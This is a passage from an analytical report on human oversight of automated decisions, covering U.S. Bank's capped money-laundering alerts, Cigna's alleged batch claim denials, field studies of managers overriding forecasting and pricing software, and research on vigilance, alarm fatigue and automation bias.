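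From 2004 the bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace. One of its tools scored transactions every month by how unusual they were for the customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of every alert above a certain level of risk. That number fell from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also ran 22 rules, known as queries, that looked for particular signs of suspicious activity, and it capped the number of alerts from the six that usually produced the most.

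Staff usually justified the cuts from 1,500 to 500 by saying that investigators should concentrate on the queries, which were more likely to find something. But the bank capped the queries too, which undermined that justification. Internal documents from as early as 2005 described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". For much of the period the bank had 25 to 30 investigators, and in 2012, with more than $340 billion in assets, it had 32.

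In June 2013 a report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, some possibly more than once, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) also describes a rule that stopped the queries from generating a new alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the account's activity became. A limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts.

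### What staff found below the threshold

The bank did check whether the caps made it miss suspicious activity. From at least 2007, staff investigated small samples of the alerts just below the cut-off and counted how many led to a suspicious activity report. A low rate would have suggested that the cut-off was in about the right place.

By October 2009 they had tested 47 alerts, and 17 of them had led to reports. In a memo that December, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer gave this rate as 26%, though 17 out of 47 is 36%. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told him that the rates over the previous year had averaged between 30% and 80% for the four queries they tested.

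Alerts just below a cut-off are probably the most suspicious of those left out, so the bank couldn't assume that a third or more of all its uninvestigated alerts deserved a report. But a slightly lower cut-off would have added these alerts, so the tests were good evidence for lowering it. Members of the committee that set the caps wanted to do so, but didn't have enough investigators.

In his December 2009 memo to the chief compliance officer, the anti-money-laundering officer described his team as "stretched dangerously thin". He expected suspicious activity reports that year to be 47% higher than in 2007, with only 15.6% more staff. He asked for a meeting and got no answer. He wrote again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators. An examiner from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had also repeatedly warned bank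 officials against basing the amount of monitoring on the size of the staff.

In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests. According to the minutes, most customers the tests identified would eventually cross the threshold anyway, and investigators would look at them then. The analysis behind this claim used a small sample, in which fewer than half the customers had crossed the threshold. The bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity and it wasn't providing the staff to deal with it. The employee who wrote the minutes left this reason out, partly because he knew the regulator could ask to see them.

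A new anti-money-laundering officer arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts from the scoring tool. In February 2013 staff replaced it with a fixed score cutoff, but chose one that would still produce about 500 alerts a month. The caps on the queries stayed until 2014. The chief compliance officer told the new managers that the regulator knew all about the bank's monitoring practices, which was untrue, and he removed the alert caps from a presentation they had drafted for the chief executive.

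At the imaginary retailer, the lamp fault continued because nobody had both the knowledge and the power to fix it. U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer had the warnings in writing and oversaw the whole programme. He may not have had the authority to approve a large budget, but he could have warned the people who did. On Sterz and colleagues' account, he lacked the intention to avert the risk.

The caps came to light in early 2014, when the OCC assigned a new examiner who had previously worked at the bank.

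### The cost of the caps

The bank later reviewed transactions from several six-month periods, mostly without the old restrictions. This produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 late reports, on transactions worth about $719 million. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports, covering more than $318 million in transactions, to alerts that the caps had suppressed. The others came from poor monitoring of high-risk customers and of money transfers at the bank's branches. The review covered only part of the time the caps were in place, so the number of missed reports was probably much higher.

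In February 2018 the parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million to the Justice Department, and the OCC fined the bank $75 million. FinCEN set a penalty of $185 million but required only $70 million as a separate payment, provided the parent company paid what it owed under its agreement with prosecutors. Adding $528 million, $75 million and $185 million therefore overstates the total. Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* puts the combined fines and forfeitures at more than $613 million.

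Two years later FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. FinCEN's director said that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that capping the alerts was dangerous. Regulators often punish only the company, so this penalty is a rare case of the tracing that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call for, which links an outcome to a particular person who understood the problem.

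The bank eventually chose the option in the first row of the table, but years late. By the time of the settlement, it had spent more than $200 million on improvements and had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

### When is a limit on alerts reasonable?

U.S. Bank could never have investigated everything its software flagged. If each of the 57,000 customers in the wire report had needed an hour, 30 investigators working 150 hours a month each would have taken more than a year to review one month's alerts. Most of that work would not have produced a report. Even the bank's later search through old transactions, ordered by a regulator, produced only about one report for every 11 alerts.

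An unlimited queue can therefore undermine review as much as a cap does. An urgent case can wait behind thousands of harmless ones, and an investigator who has just closed ten false alerts may expect the eleventh to be false too. The organisation needs a threshold for review and can use evidence about the cases to set it.

At the refund desk, a 12-minute review costs £4 if a reviewer costs £20 an hour, and stopping a false claim saves £40. Reviewing claims with a given score is therefore worth the cost if at least one in ten of them is false. Allowing for the trouble that reviews cause honest customers would raise that proportion a little. The retailer can set the threshold at the score where reviews become worthwhile and count the claims above it. If there are 400 a day, it needs 12 reviewers.

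Now suppose the retailer has only five and caps the queue at 175. Staff test a sample of claims just below the cap and find that 36% are false, the same rate U.S. Bank found in 2009. For each review it skips there, the retailer saves £4 but loses £14.40 on average. If only one in 50 had been false, it could have raised the threshold further and reviewed fewer claims than its staff had time for.

A bank can't rely on the same calculation, because the law requires it to report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime. But it still has to decide how unusual a transaction must be before anyone looks at it. The U.S. Department of Justice says that managers should test thresholds against the bank's own risks and document their reasons, that someone independent should validate the system, and that the bank should provide enough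 staff for the work.

In risk-based tuning, the organisation decides which cases need review based on what they contain, then works out how many staff it needs, whereas a staffing cap limits alerts to the number existing staff can handle. Both methods could produce the same number of alerts on a given day, and the settings page won't show which one the organisation used. U.S. Bank's fixed score in 2013 looked like a risk-based threshold but limited alerts in the same way as the old cap.

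When a test below the threshold found real cases, U.S. Bank stopped the test. An organisation that sets its threshold by risk would lower it or find another way to catch those cases. If it couldn't yet afford the staff, it could keep the threshold where the evidence puts it and show on the dashboard how many cases above it nobody has reviewed.

### How a speed target favours the machine's answer

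When a manager shortens reviews instead of raising the threshold, she usually does so by setting a target. A target for the number of cases can favor one decision over another, even though it appears neutral, because a case often reaches the reviewer with a proposed answer, and agreeing with it takes less time than changing it.

Suppose the engine proposes to refuse a claim. A reviewer needs four minutes to check the file and agree. To overturn the refusal she needs 20 minutes, because she has to ring the customer and write down her reasons. In seven hours she can agree with 105 refusals. If she overturns ten, she has time to agree with only 55 others, so her count for the day is 65 and she looks slow to her manager.

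Debby Day, a doctor, gives a similar account of her time as a medical director at the American health insurer Cigna, where she decided whether the company should pay for treatments. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong) quotes her as saying, "Deny, deny, deny. That's how you hit your numbers". According to Newser, Day reviewed cases that nurses had already flagged for denial, and she says the fastest way to finish one was essentially to rubber-stamp it. She also says Cigna expected doctors to review some cases in as little as four minutes, according to the blog Ethical Psychology (2024).

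Day also alleges that a dashboard logged how long doctors took and that managers used the doctors' speed to decide raises and bonuses, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Cigna calls her a disgruntled former employee. It says its policies don't encourage denials and that it didn't use the scores to track individual doctors. Cigna also said the reporters' copy of the dashboard was inaccurate, and that the company was "reassessing its use" of the dashboard because the tool had created "inadvertent confusion".

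These remain one person's allegations. Day knew the job first-hand, but she retired after Cigna had put her on a performance improvement programme, so she may have reason to resent the company. Even if Cigna is right about how it used the scores, the dashboard could still have affected decisions, because a doctor who believes that her bonus depends on her speed has a reason to hurry.

An employer can also set a target for agreement with the software. For example, the retailer might require each reviewer's total payouts to stay within 1% of what the engine recommended. At 12 minutes each, a reviewer handles 700 claims in a month of 20 working days. If the engine recommends paying 400 of them, for a total of £16,000, her payouts can differ by £160, or four claims. If the engine has wrongly refused 35, she can correct four and must let the other 31 stand. A health insurer could create the same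 problem by telling staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation close to a predicted length. Managers then couldn't tell from a fall in disagreements whether the prediction had improved.

According to the insurance broker NFP, a US Senate committee report found that AI-based claims software had contributed to a surge in the largest insurers' denials of care after hospital stays. That finding doesn't separate the effect of staff targets from the effect of the software.

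### A second per claim at Cigna

The best-known allegations about very short reviews also concern Cigna. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment appropriate. If not, the software marks the claim for denial, and a medical director signs off. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. One former employee said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

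According to internal documents the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. For comparison, ProPublica cites testimony from a court case about another insurer, Aetna, that a medical director can rule on 10,000 cases a year. A doctor who works 2,000 hours a year would have 12 minutes per case. At that pace, 300,000 denials would take 60,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 180 doctors for two months.

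One medical director's monthly scorecards recorded 121,000 denials in the two months. Even if she had done nothing else all day, she would have had less than ten seconds to review each one.

Cigna had a financial reason to avoid full reviews. Former executives said that processing a denial the usual way, through a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests on the list cost about that much, so it had been cheaper to pay for them without checking. PxDx made denials cheap to process. In 2014, Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after its staff estimated that this would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

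Alan Muney, the doctor whose team built the system, defends it, saying that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that having a doctor review each one would require hiring many more doctors. If a policy really excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor who spends 12 minutes on the file may only confirm what the software found. But his argument holds only if the list is right and the diagnosis code captures everything that matters about the patient.

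Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer decided that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Van Terheyden is a doctor, so he was better placed than most patients to contest the refusal.

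In one document, Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal. If 15,000 of the 300,000 people had appealed and four in five had won, Cigna would have reversed 12,000 denials, or 4% of the total. A manager could easily read that as a 96% success rate, although it would be almost no evidence of whether Cigna was right to deny the 285,000 people who didn't appeal.

### What the courts have decided

Cigna called the 2023 article "biased and incomplete". It says it created PxDx to speed up the payment of routine claims, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit by Cigna members, the company disputes the 1.2-second figure. It says doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted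 with the claim" before approving a denial. That description doesn't mention the patient's medical records. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what the doctors did and partly about whether checking a code against a policy counts as a medical review. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The members sued in July 2023. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd treated their allegations as true, as a judge generally must at that stage. He dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let some members pursue two other claims, that Cigna had breached its duty to act in members' interests and that it had broken California's unfair competition law. As Courthouse News points out, such a ruling doesn't decide whether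 the claims are correct.

The judge did conclude, on the evidence before him, that PxDx had never handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer stated that a PxDx denial always comes with a separate letter and that these three claims had none, and the plaintiffs offered no evidence against this. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes the same difficulty in other lawsuits, where insurers deny that an algorithm handled the claim and patients struggle to prove otherwise. Even a patient who correctly suspects a hasty decision may be unable to find out how the insurer made it.

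By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask the court to let them represent other members as a class. The existing schedule puts the trial in November 2027. The judge hasn't yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

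The time stamps on the batches could settle the argument over 1.2 seconds. It would also help to know how often doctors took a claim out of a batch and paid it. If they did this regularly, some of them were exercising judgement, however quickly they worked. If they almost never did, either the list was nearly perfect or their signatures added nothing, and finding out which would require a proper review of a sample of the denied claims.

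## Do managers' overrides improve automated operations decisions?

If Cigna's doctors had regularly taken claims out of the batches and paid them, they might still have picked the wrong ones. Retailers and manufacturers can more easily judge whether an override was right, because they soon learn how much of a product they sold. At several of these companies, researchers have compared what the software proposed with what managers did instead. The managers had the authority to change the result before it took effect, so the studies mainly test whether their judgement was better than the software's.

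### Adjusted sales forecasts

A biscuit maker's software usually forecasts next month's orders from shops by extending the pattern of past sales, and staff then raise or lower the forecasts for products they know something about. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies to see whether such adjustments helped. In three of the companies, they made forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

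*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, gives more detailed results. Three of the companies made medicines, food and household products, and forecast sales monthly. The fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. Staff changed at least 61% of each manufacturer's forecasts, but only 14% of the retailer's forecasts for one group of products and 8% for another. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual sales, excluding the most extreme cases.

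| Adjustment | Error of the software's forecast | Error after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% |

This measure is somewhat biased against upward adjustments, because a forecast that is too low can be at most 100% out, while one that is too high can be out by any amount. At the manufacturers, the median error after upward adjustments fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very bad forecasts probably caused most of the increase in the average error. At the retailer, however, the median error doubled.

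A simpler test is whether sales differed from the software's forecast in the direction the staff expected. The retailer's staff were right about only 36% of their small upward adjustments, which is worse than chance. They were right about 61% of large upward adjustments, 77% of small downward ones and 82% of large downward ones. The manufacturers' staff also did better with large adjustments and with downward ones.

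Fildes and colleagues assume that people make large changes to a forecast only when they have information they trust, such as the date of a promotion. A small change may be a response to chance. Suppose the software correctly forecasts average sales of 100 boxes a week, and actual sales vary randomly between 80 and 120. One good week doesn't help predict the next, so a planner who responds to it by raising the forecast to 105 makes the forecast worse on average.

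Errors in upward adjustments look more like optimism than bad timing. Fildes and colleagues found little support for the idea that staff had foreseen a real rise in sales but expected it a month too early. At the manufacturers, a third of the adjustments that followed a wrong one were also wrong, and the share was 43% for upward adjustments. Some planners may raise forecasts on purpose because they would rather have spare stock than empty shelves. But ordering systems are designed for unbiased forecasts, so padding them raises costs.

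The retailer's staff were also working with a poor forecast. On average, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software's forecast or the adjusted one. Some of the benefit of the downward adjustments therefore came from correcting the software's poor forecasts. These data are from 2003 to 2005, and staff with better software may have fewer errors to correct.

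### Overruling a result or correcting an input

Two field experiments measured profit directly, because an accurate forecast doesn't always lead to a profitable decision. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged parts for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the company followed the software in roughly 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. A difference in profit therefore probably came from the merchants' decisions and not from differences between the stores.

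The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing but reduced it for mature and declining products. The merchants may have known things that weren't yet in the sales records. When a car model is three years old, few of its owners have needed a new water pump, but a merchant who knows how many of the cars are on the road can expect demand soon. For a twenty-year-old model, the software has plenty of past sales to work with, and the merchant may keep the part mainly because she remembers when it sold well.

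*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a newer experiment, at a spare-parts chain, with the opposite overall result. Merchants could change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and their changes increased profitability by 4.92% on average compared with leaving everything to the software. The benefit varied with the merchants' motivation, opportunity and ability.

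The results may differ because the merchants intervened at different points. In the 2020 experiment they replaced the software's output. In the newer one they corrected an input, and the algorithm still calculated how much stock to hold. A merchant who hears that a large garage is about to open nearby can raise the forecast without working out the cost of storing the extra parts. But the experiments covered different decisions, and neither compared the two kinds of override, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

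### What Zara's managers were watching

At the end of each season, the Spanish fashion retailer Zara holds a clearance sale of about 10 to 12 weeks. A manager for each country decides every week which prices to cut. In 2008 Zara tested software that recommended prices to maximize revenue, and clearance revenue rose by 5.8% in the two countries that took part. The company then introduced the software elsewhere but left the final decision to the managers.

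*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied 374,366 pricing decisions from seven of these sales. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted the recommended price 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in countries where another firm ran them as a franchise. When managers disagreed with the software, they chose a lower price more often than a higher one. The median recommendation was no price cut, while the median cut that managers made was 19.9%.

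The managers seem to have kept a habit from before the software arrived, when they cut the price of anything that wasn't selling fast enough to run out by the end of the sale. The new screen still prominently displayed stock levels and the speed of sales, and managers were more likely to depart from a recommendation when the stock would take longer to run out. A store can make more money by selling most of its coats at €60 than all of them at €30, even if selling everything feels like success. Zara paid the managers in proportion to revenue, so they had no obvious financial reason to clear the shelves.

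Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it added a revenue measure, the money taken so far as a percentage of the initial stock's value at full price. This had no clear effect on how often managers followed the software. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Adherence in franchise countries then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to countries where Zara owned the stores. A manager can probably interpret a score of 43 more easily when she can see that she scored 47 a year earlier.

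This evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomised experiment, because every country got the new screen at the same time. The managers in the comparison group had also helped design the changes, which may have affected their behaviour. Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern would occur anyway, since people with unusually high or low scores in one period tend to score closer to the average in the next.

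The study also measured how closely managers followed the software's recommendations, not the profit or loss from each override. Zara's revenue measure improved as adherence rose, and the 2008 pilot gives some reason to think the recommendations were good. Still, a manager who knew that a local festival was about to fill the shops might have been right to ignore the recommendations that week.

### When does a manager know better?

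A short sales history is probably the clearest sign that a manager can help. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the software when past data were scarce or the environment was very uncertain. *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, a thesis that includes a randomised field experiment, reports that a model's prices for business customers were more profitable in most cases, but human judgement was better for uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

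The finding on uncertainty seems to conflict with that of Fildes and colleagues, who found that adjustments helped more when sales were less erratic, but there is more than one kind of uncertainty. When a product is new, the software has little data to learn from, and a manager who has talked to customers may know a lot more. But the manager can only guess at sales of an old product that vary for no discoverable reason.

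Managers may not need to see a model's track record to judge when to override it. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers in a study of stocking decisions chose effectively when to override a model, even though they had no explicit indicators of its performance. They were better than the model at anticipating changes in a product's chance of selling.

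But even a knowledgeable manager can make a bad decision. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* also reports that overrides can do harm when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have the wrong incentives. For example, a sales director might press a planner to raise the forecast for his new product so that every store stocks it. A store manager whose bonus depends on avoiding empty shelves might double every order if the cost of the wasted food comes out of somebody else's budget.

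The quality of the software matters as well. In a study of car loans, sales staff who could discount the lender's list rates earned it about 9% to 11% more profit than the list rates would have. But the list rates weren't very good. Columbia Business School reports that rates optimised centrally for each market could have increased profits by up to another 27%. That figure is an estimate, not a trial result. If it is roughly right, the staff improved on the list rates but did worse than optimised rates would have.

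### Orders that arrive too early

So far, the software's objective has been roughly the same as the manager's. An override can also be right because the software leaves out a cost that the manager has to deal with.

van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, examined orders, deliveries and till records for 19,417 combinations of product and store at five supermarkets. Software advised the store managers on what to order, and the managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. How much they did this depended partly on how large a case of the product was compared with its average sales, and on how much shelf space it had. van Donselaar and colleagues concluded that the managers added value, because they took account of two factors that the software ignored. This was a study of ordinary business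 records without a randomised comparison, so it shows a sensible pattern more clearly than it shows how much money the managers saved.

Staff time is an obvious reason to move an order. Suppose the software recommends that 30 cases of tinned tomatoes arrive on Saturday, but the manager has them delivered on Thursday. Each case costs 5p a day to hold, so the change costs the store £3. Unpacking and shelving all 30 cases takes two hours. Staff have time to do this on Thursday, but on Saturday they are all at the tills, and the manager would have to pay someone £26 for two extra hours. The dashboard includes the cost of holding stock but not the cost of labour, so it shows a £3 loss even though her decision saved the business £23.

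The saving depends on shelf space. If the shelf has room for only ten cases on Thursday, the other 20 go to the storeroom and somebody still has to unpack them on Saturday. The manager can see how much room the shelf has, but the software may have only an old floor plan.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), the abstract of a talk about a field experiment, describes similar behaviour by store managers, who delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't. The abstract suggests that behavioural biases may be the cause. That's possible, but the timing of the orders isn't enough to distinguish a biased manager from one who is trying to avoid having her staff restock shelves on Saturday.

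An override can improve a decision when the system leaves out a cost, such as the loss of a customer. Suppose a refund engine estimates that a £40 claim has a 60% chance of being false, and its designers set it to count only the money paid on false claims. It then calculates that paying costs £24 on average and refusing costs nothing. But if the retailer refuses an honest customer, she will shop elsewhere and the retailer will lose £100 in future profit. There is a 40% chance that this customer is honest, so refusing costs £40 on average, and a reviewer who overrides the engine and pays the claim makes the better decision. In six out of ten such cases, the claim will be false and the dashboard will record the override as a £40 loss.

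### Larger boxes at Alibaba

Software in the warehouses of the Chinese retail group Alibaba tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order, to leave as little empty space as possible. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers departed from the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that this increased packing time.

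Some workers had information that the software lacked and found a better solution. For example, a worker might see that a jacket can be folded smaller than its recorded size. Others were unable or unwilling to follow the instructions exactly. If six items fit into a box only in one particular arrangement, a worker may try twice and then use a larger box.

Sun and colleagues used past data to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the old software or the new. Among the targeted packages, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

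Disciplining workers for using large boxes might also have reduced overrides, but it would not have made the instructions easier to follow. The researchers treated the overrides as evidence about the software. They didn't need to assume that the workers were right, because even a clumsy attempt to follow an instruction shows that some people will find it difficult.

### What can an override rate show?

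Many dashboards could easily show the share of recommendations that people change. Suppose two managers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each overrides 100. For simplicity, assume that overriding a wrong recommendation always fixes it and overriding a right one always spoils it.

| | Manager A | Manager B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong recommendations she fixes | 80 | 10 |
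| Right recommendations she spoils | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 40 | 180 |

Without overrides, 100 decisions would have been wrong. Manager A removed more than half of these errors, while Manager B nearly doubled their number, even though both overrode decisions at the same rate.

The override rate is more useful if the company also knows how often the software is wrong, perhaps from checking a random sample. If the software is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and a manager overrides only 20, she can't have fixed more than 20 of the 100 errors. If she overrides 400, at least 300 of her changes replaced a recommendation that was right. These limits hold however skilled she is, but the best and worst possible results are still far apart.

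A low override rate doesn't prove that people agree with the software. In a pharmacy chain's field experiment, *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* found that local managers didn't start setting their own prices until two months after the company allowed them to. Someone who looked only at the first month's figures could have concluded that they were happy with the central prices. Even a manager who accepts a recommendation may not have been influenced by it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that the records can't show whether a Zara manager changed her mind after seeing the recommended price or had already planned to charge it.

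The override rate can also change for reasons that have little to do with the recommendations' quality. When Zara's managers had one more price to set within a group of products, those in countries where Zara owned the stores overrode the software about 2.6 percentage points more often. Franchise managers did so 1.5 points less often, perhaps because they left the extra work to the software. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research by McKinley and colleagues that combined two laboratory experiments with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. Planners reacted more strongly to errors when they thought the forecast came from AI, and made larger adjustments when it performed poorly. A company that replaces its old forecasting software with AI might therefore see larger overrides even if the AI makes no more mistakes.

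Looking at where overrides occur is usually more informative. If store managers mostly change orders for products that come in large cases, someone should check whether the software allows for shelf space and unpacking. If one manager overrides far more often than others who sell the same products, she may know something about her customers, or she may be working toward a different target. Asking managers for their reasons would help distinguish these explanations, as long as giving a reason takes little time.

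To learn whether overrides help, a company has to find out what would have happened without them. This is easy for a sales forecast, because the company can keep the software's original number and compare it with actual sales. For most other decisions, it can see only the result of the choice it made. The car-parts retailer solved this problem by ignoring its merchants' overrides in a random selection of stores. With that method, the software's decision sometimes stands even though an experienced person thinks it is wrong. This may be acceptable when deciding whether to keep a water pump on a shelf, but it would be much harder to justify when deciding whether to pay for someone's medical treatment.

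## Can people watching a screen catch the errors that matter?

Company records can show whether managers' changes improved results on average, but they seldom show whether a manager noticed a particular mistake, because nobody knows the right answer in most real cases. Experimenters can choose cases with known answers, then count how many of the software's errors people catch and how many of its correct decisions they wrongly change.

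### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can miss an error by approving a wrong decision or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound one. Both matter because, under the definition Gaube and colleagues use, effective oversight reduces the risks that human intervention introduces as well as the risks from the AI.

Signal detection theory separates two things that affect these mistakes. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from sound ones, and her decision threshold is how suspicious a case must look before she flags it. More information about the case can raise her sensitivity. Telling her to be more careful probably only lowers her threshold, so she catches more errors but also flags more sound decisions.

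Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets ten wrong. A reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. She flags eight errors and about 50 correct decisions, so only about 14% of her flags are right. If half of the decisions had been wrong, about 94% of her flags would have been right.

The next table shows what happens if she changes her threshold but not her sensitivity. It assumes that her levels of suspicion form two bell curves of the same width, one for sound decisions and one, centred higher, for wrong decisions.

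| Her threshold | Errors caught, out of 10 | Sound decisions flagged, out of 990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 198 | 5% |
| Middle | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| High | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |

The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk-assessment software, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this a normative choice. A judge who especially wants to avoid releasing people who will reoffend has to accept jailing more people who wouldn't.

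They also warn that accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can mislead. If fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is more than 95% accurate. The same problem arises at the refund desk, where a reviewer who approves all 1,000 decisions unread is 99% accurate, while the careful reviewer with the middle threshold is only 95% accurate.

Researchers often measure sensitivity separately from the threshold by using the "area under the curve", or AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound decision. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The reviewer in the table would score 0.96. In one review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, software that predicts defendants' behaviour before trial scored between 0.64 and 0.73. A reviewer with an AUC of 0.70 would have to flag about 54% of the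 sound decisions to catch 80% of the errors, and fewer than 2% of her flags would be right.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets less practice than before but has to deal with the situations the designers couldn't automate. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display attentively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement.

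People miss rare things even when they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Later experiments suggest that this is mainly because people who rarely find anything need stronger evidence before they report a target, and decide sooner that there is nothing to find.

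If refund reviewers behaved the same way, they would miss 35 errors in 1,000 decisions when 500 were wrong, and three when ten were wrong. Better software would therefore reduce the number of missed errors, even though reviewers would miss a larger share of those that remained. But a manager who tested her reviewers on a batch with many errors would overestimate the share they catch in an ordinary week.

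### How many alerts can one person handle?

Alerts save people from watching all the time. But a reviewer who learns that six out of seven alerts are false may start to ignore them, a problem called alarm fatigue. A study of 112 American primary care clinicians by Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that their likelihood of accepting a computer's reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. This is a correlation in ordinary records, so it may partly reflect that visits with more reminders were more complicated.

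Industrial control rooms have guidance on how many alarms an operator should get. Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, gives these averages for normal operation:

| Average rate for one operator | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
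| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

A 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, did much to prompt this work. Two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before it. Britain's safety regulator later commissioned a survey of control rooms, and the guidance rests mainly on this kind of industrial experience. The figures are therefore a sensible guide to workload, but they don't come from experiments that measured how many faults operators miss at each alarm rate.

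If the retailer installed alert software as accurate as the reviewer with the middle threshold, the software would produce about 1,150 alerts a day from 20,000 claims. Each of the five reviewers would get an alert about every two minutes, which EEMUA considers over-demanding, and each refund alert takes 12 minutes to investigate. Raising the threshold until each reviewer got one alert every ten minutes would bring the workload closer to what they can handle, but the software would catch only about half of the 200 errors.

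### Does better software make reviewers careless?

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions the problem of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models automation bias as a reasonable response to good software.

A recruiter has to decide whether a candidate is good. The software gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1, and *a* measures how precise the software is. If half of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

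s^(a−1) / [s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)]

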